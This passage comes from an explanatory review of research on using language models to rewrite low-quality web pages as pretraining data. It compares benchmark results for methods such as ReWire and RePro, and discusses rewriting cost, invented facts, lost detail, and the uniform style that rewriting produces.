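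| Model size | Training tokens | Passes over good text alone | Good text alone | Good text and rewrites | Good text from twice as many pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 28.8 billion | 4 | 0.289 | 0.299 | 0.294 |
| 3 billion | 55.9 billion | 4 | 0.362 | 0.375 | 0.369 |
| 7 billion | 138 billion | 4 | 0.420 | 0.445 | 0.425 |
| 7 billion | 276 billion | 8 | 0.456 | 0.479 | 0.474 |

Rewrites helped in every row, and they helped more than a doubled supply of pages did. But the 3-billion-parameter result depends on giving good text 60% of the training. With equal shares, the score was 0.364, hardly better than with good text alone. Rewrites without any original text did worse than good text at both sizes tested (0.270 and 0.317).

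Yu and Xiong repeated the comparison with several methods, always in equal shares. For ReWire, they used the rewrites that Meta released, which were based on a different set of pages.

| Model size | Good text alone | Wikipedia-style rewrites added | ReWire added | RePro added (1B rewriter) | RePro added (4B rewriter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.201 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
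| 1.4 billion | 0.286 | 0.283 | 0.290 | 0.297 | 0.299 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.354 | 0.340 | 0.356 | 0.367 | 0.363 |

Wikipedia-style rewrites made the two larger models worse than repeating the good text did. ReWire's advantage over good text was half a point or less at these sizes. When Yu and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on ReScraper's text, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.4 points, so ReWire's advantage could be chance. RePro's gain of nearly 3 points in the smallest model is much too large to be chance. With 50% more training, RePro's gain in the 2.8-billion-parameter model grew from 1.3 points to 1.7.

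Yu and Xiong also tested whether the compute used for rewriting would be better used for more training. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on four times as many tokens without rewrites, and it scored 0.279, compared with 0.297 for RePro. However, this model was a weak baseline because they had loosened the filter to supply four times as much distinct text, and it scored lower than a model trained on only the best text for a quarter of the time (0.286).

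Nemotron-CC gives weaker evidence for rewriting low-quality pages. Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens. Replacing raw low-quality pages with their rewrites raised the average over ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0. A different mixture, with eight passes over the good pages and less low- and medium-quality text, scored 55.8 without rewriting. Replacing four of those eight passes with synthetic text raised this to 56.7. Most of Nemotron-CC's synthetic text comes from good pages, so the last result mainly supports training on varied versions of good text. Tramel reports a similar result from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, where training once on ten different rephrasings worked at least as well as training ten times on one.

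The closest comparison for ReScraper is training data that leaves out the rewritten pages and repeats the remaining text slightly more often. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 0.252 when trained on that data and 0.273 when trained with the rewrites, which made up about 11% of the tokens. This is a large gain from so little text, but each score comes from a single training run.

In an independent test, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of rewriting depends on what the rewrites replace. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, they sorted FineWeb pages by educational score, had a 1-billion-parameter model turn them into tutorials, and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on about 21 billion tokens each. The table gives the average score over 12 tests, out of 100.

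| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Low-quality FineWeb pages | 8.8 |
| Good FineWeb pages | 11.8 |
| Half good FineWeb pages, half rewritten low-quality pages | 13.0 |
| Half good FineWeb pages, half rewritten good pages | 14.3 |
| DCLM | 13.8 |
| Half DCLM, half rewritten low-quality pages | 12.6 |

Adding rewritten low-quality pages to good FineWeb pages improved results, but adding them to DCLM made results worse. Starting from a better dataset helped more than rewriting poor pages, and rewriting good pages helped most. Nguyen and colleagues did get better results than with DCLM text alone, probably in part because they discarded nine-tenths of their rewrites. Adding rewrites without this step can produce a worse model.

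### The cost of rewriting

Tramel estimates the computing cost of a project with rewriting as

C = 6 × P × D + 2 × p × d

P is the new model's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it trains on, while p is the rewriter's parameter count and d is the number of tokens it writes. Generating Nemotron-CC's 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model takes about 4.6 × 10²² operations, or 15% of the number needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the full dataset.

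By the same formula, ReWire's 400 billion tokens took nearly ten times as much computation as training its 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens. Nguyen and colleagues argue that developers can spread this computation over many models and more passes through the data. Yu and Xiong estimate that rewriting 72 billion tokens takes 63,360 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor with ReWire and 727 hours with RePro's smaller rewriter, including the time to train that rewriter.

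### Invented facts and lost detail

Some rewriting failures are easy to detect, such as switching language, repeating the same text endlessly or producing malformed text. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes filters that remove such output, but a fluent rewrite that contains a false statement passes them.

One of ReWire's examples shows how far a rewrite can depart from its source. The original is a spam page of random words, with search phrases such as "insert excel into onenote" scattered through it. Llama turned it into a guide with three numbered methods for inserting a spreadsheet into OneNote. None of those instructions were on the page, so Llama must have generated them.

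Nguyen and colleagues measured such changes by converting 1,000 pages and their rewrites into lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning, then comparing them. ReWire's versions were closer in meaning to their sources than unrelated pages were, but not as close as Wikipedia-style paraphrases. Llama's rewrites contained the most invented material when the original page was short, had little information or listed many unrelated things.

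They also tested the trained models on TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats common misconceptions. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one version of the test rose from 23.4% to 26.6% when they added rewrites. This is mildly reassuring about the model as a whole, but it doesn't show that the rewrites are true, because an error about a minor battle or a software menu would not affect the score.

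Yu and Xiong used a more direct check. For 30,000 pages, they had a language model list the key points in the original and judge whether the rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted each one. RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the points and omitted up to 92% fewer points than rewrites from the prompted methods. The check covers only points in the original, so it does not count new claims, which are the main risk with ReWire.

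A short page about the 1915 Gallipoli campaign illustrates the difference. It lists five facts, including the number of deaths by country. ReWire expanded the list into a six-paragraph essay that mentions the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and Winston Churchill's resignation. The rewriter that Yu and Xiong trained without faithfulness checks gave 19 May as the start of the operation, but the landings began on 25 April.

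RePro's version departs slightly from the page's content and structure, although Yu and Xiong describe it as strictly faithful to both. It replaces the bulleted list with sentences and says that the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances", which the page does not mention. It also changes "deaths" to "casualties", which in military history usually includes the wounded. An automatic judge could easily accept all these changes.

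Yu and colleagues compared ReScraper's rewrites with their sources using BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context. The rewrites averaged 0.89 out of 1, and almost all scored above 0.80. But a high score doesn't rule out factual errors, because a rewrite with one wrong date would still share nearly all its words with the source.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check Nemotron-CC's rewrites for accuracy or fidelity. After they replaced low-quality pages with rewrites, their model's MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1, even though its average score rose. They suggest that misinformation from the rewriter may have caused such declines. The drop is small and comes from a single run, so it could also be due to chance.

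### Knowledge from the rewriting model

If a rewriter adds facts that were not on the page, the new model learns partly from the rewriter. An improvement in the new model then doesn't show that the discarded page had any value, and the developer may do just as well by having the rewriter generate text without the page.

ReWire's results fit this explanation. Adding its rewrites raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU accuracy from 32.6% to 44.7%, while good text from twice as many pages raised it only to 35.6%. The model's average over 22 tests rose much less with the rewrites. If some of Llama's knowledge had entered the training text, we would expect a large gain on an exam of factual knowledge like MMLU. Clearer explanations in the rewrites could also have helped, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

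RePro's results are harder to explain this way. Its 1-billion-parameter rewriter worked about as well as the 4-billion-parameter one, although the larger model presumably knows more. When Yu and Xiong removed the faithfulness checks and left the rewriter free to add material, the smallest trained model's score fell from 0.217 to 0.195. A version that used rewrites of only low-quality pages kept 77% of the gain. Much of RePro's benefit therefore seems to come from making the text on discarded pages easier to learn from.

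Niklaus and colleagues found the same pattern with other prompts. Rewriters with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters were generally no better than one with 1 billion. The exception was ReWire's prompt, with which a 4-billion-parameter rewriter beat a 1-billion-parameter one by 0.9 points. The prompt's long instructions may require a larger model, or the larger model may have had more knowledge to add.

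### Uniform style

Models that rewrite pages also tend to reuse the same phrasing, so millions of pages can end up sounding alike. Niklaus and colleagues asked models of similar size to turn pages into mathematics problems. Of 10,000 results from a Qwen3 model, 7,619 opened with "Problem:". SmolLM2, a model from Hugging Face, followed the instructions less reliably. In a smaller sample, only 68% of its results had complete solutions, compared with all of Qwen3's. But SmolLM2's text trained better models, which the researchers attribute to the text's greater variety.

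If training on text with missing solutions can produce higher test scores than training on complete text, a higher score is poor evidence that the rewrites are correct.

Rewriting can also remove useful qualities of ordinary web text. Models trained on the structured rewrites did better than DCLM at factual questions and reading comprehension but worse at questions about everyday scenes and practical tasks. Adding original web text recovered much of this loss. Nguyen and colleagues counted distinct pairs of neighbouring words and found the most variety in original text, even when every sample had the same number of tokens.

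### Social media posts

None of these studies rewrites social media posts as a separate source. Some of the source pages contain writing by ordinary users, such as the interview question, but the studies don't report results for those pages separately. Their tests cover knowledge, reasoning and reading, mostly through short questions. They don't test for the behavioural harms that Xing and colleagues found after training on raw posts, such as greater willingness to answer harmful requests, more hostility and losing track of details in long texts.

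The existing methods would need changes to work on individual posts. A junk post in the X experiment had fewer than 30 tokens, and Su and colleagues discard any rewrite shorter than 50 tokens. RePro's length limit would keep the rewrite of a 30-token post below 38 tokens, so training on it would still give a model no practice with long texts. ReWire would allow a longer rewrite, but Llama added the most invented content when rewriting short pages with little information.

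Rewriting could make an insulting post polite but keep its false claim, and the polite version might pass a quality filter more easily. Rewriting could also remove the slang, dialect and emojis that helped models understand social media.

Researchers could test directly, and at little expense, whether rewriting helps. They could train one copy of Llama 3 8B on the original junk posts and another on rewritten versions, with the same number of tokens and the same instruction tuning, then repeat the reasoning, long-text and safety tests. They would also need a control condition with rewritten ordinary web pages, because a model might improve after training on any text from a capable rewriter.
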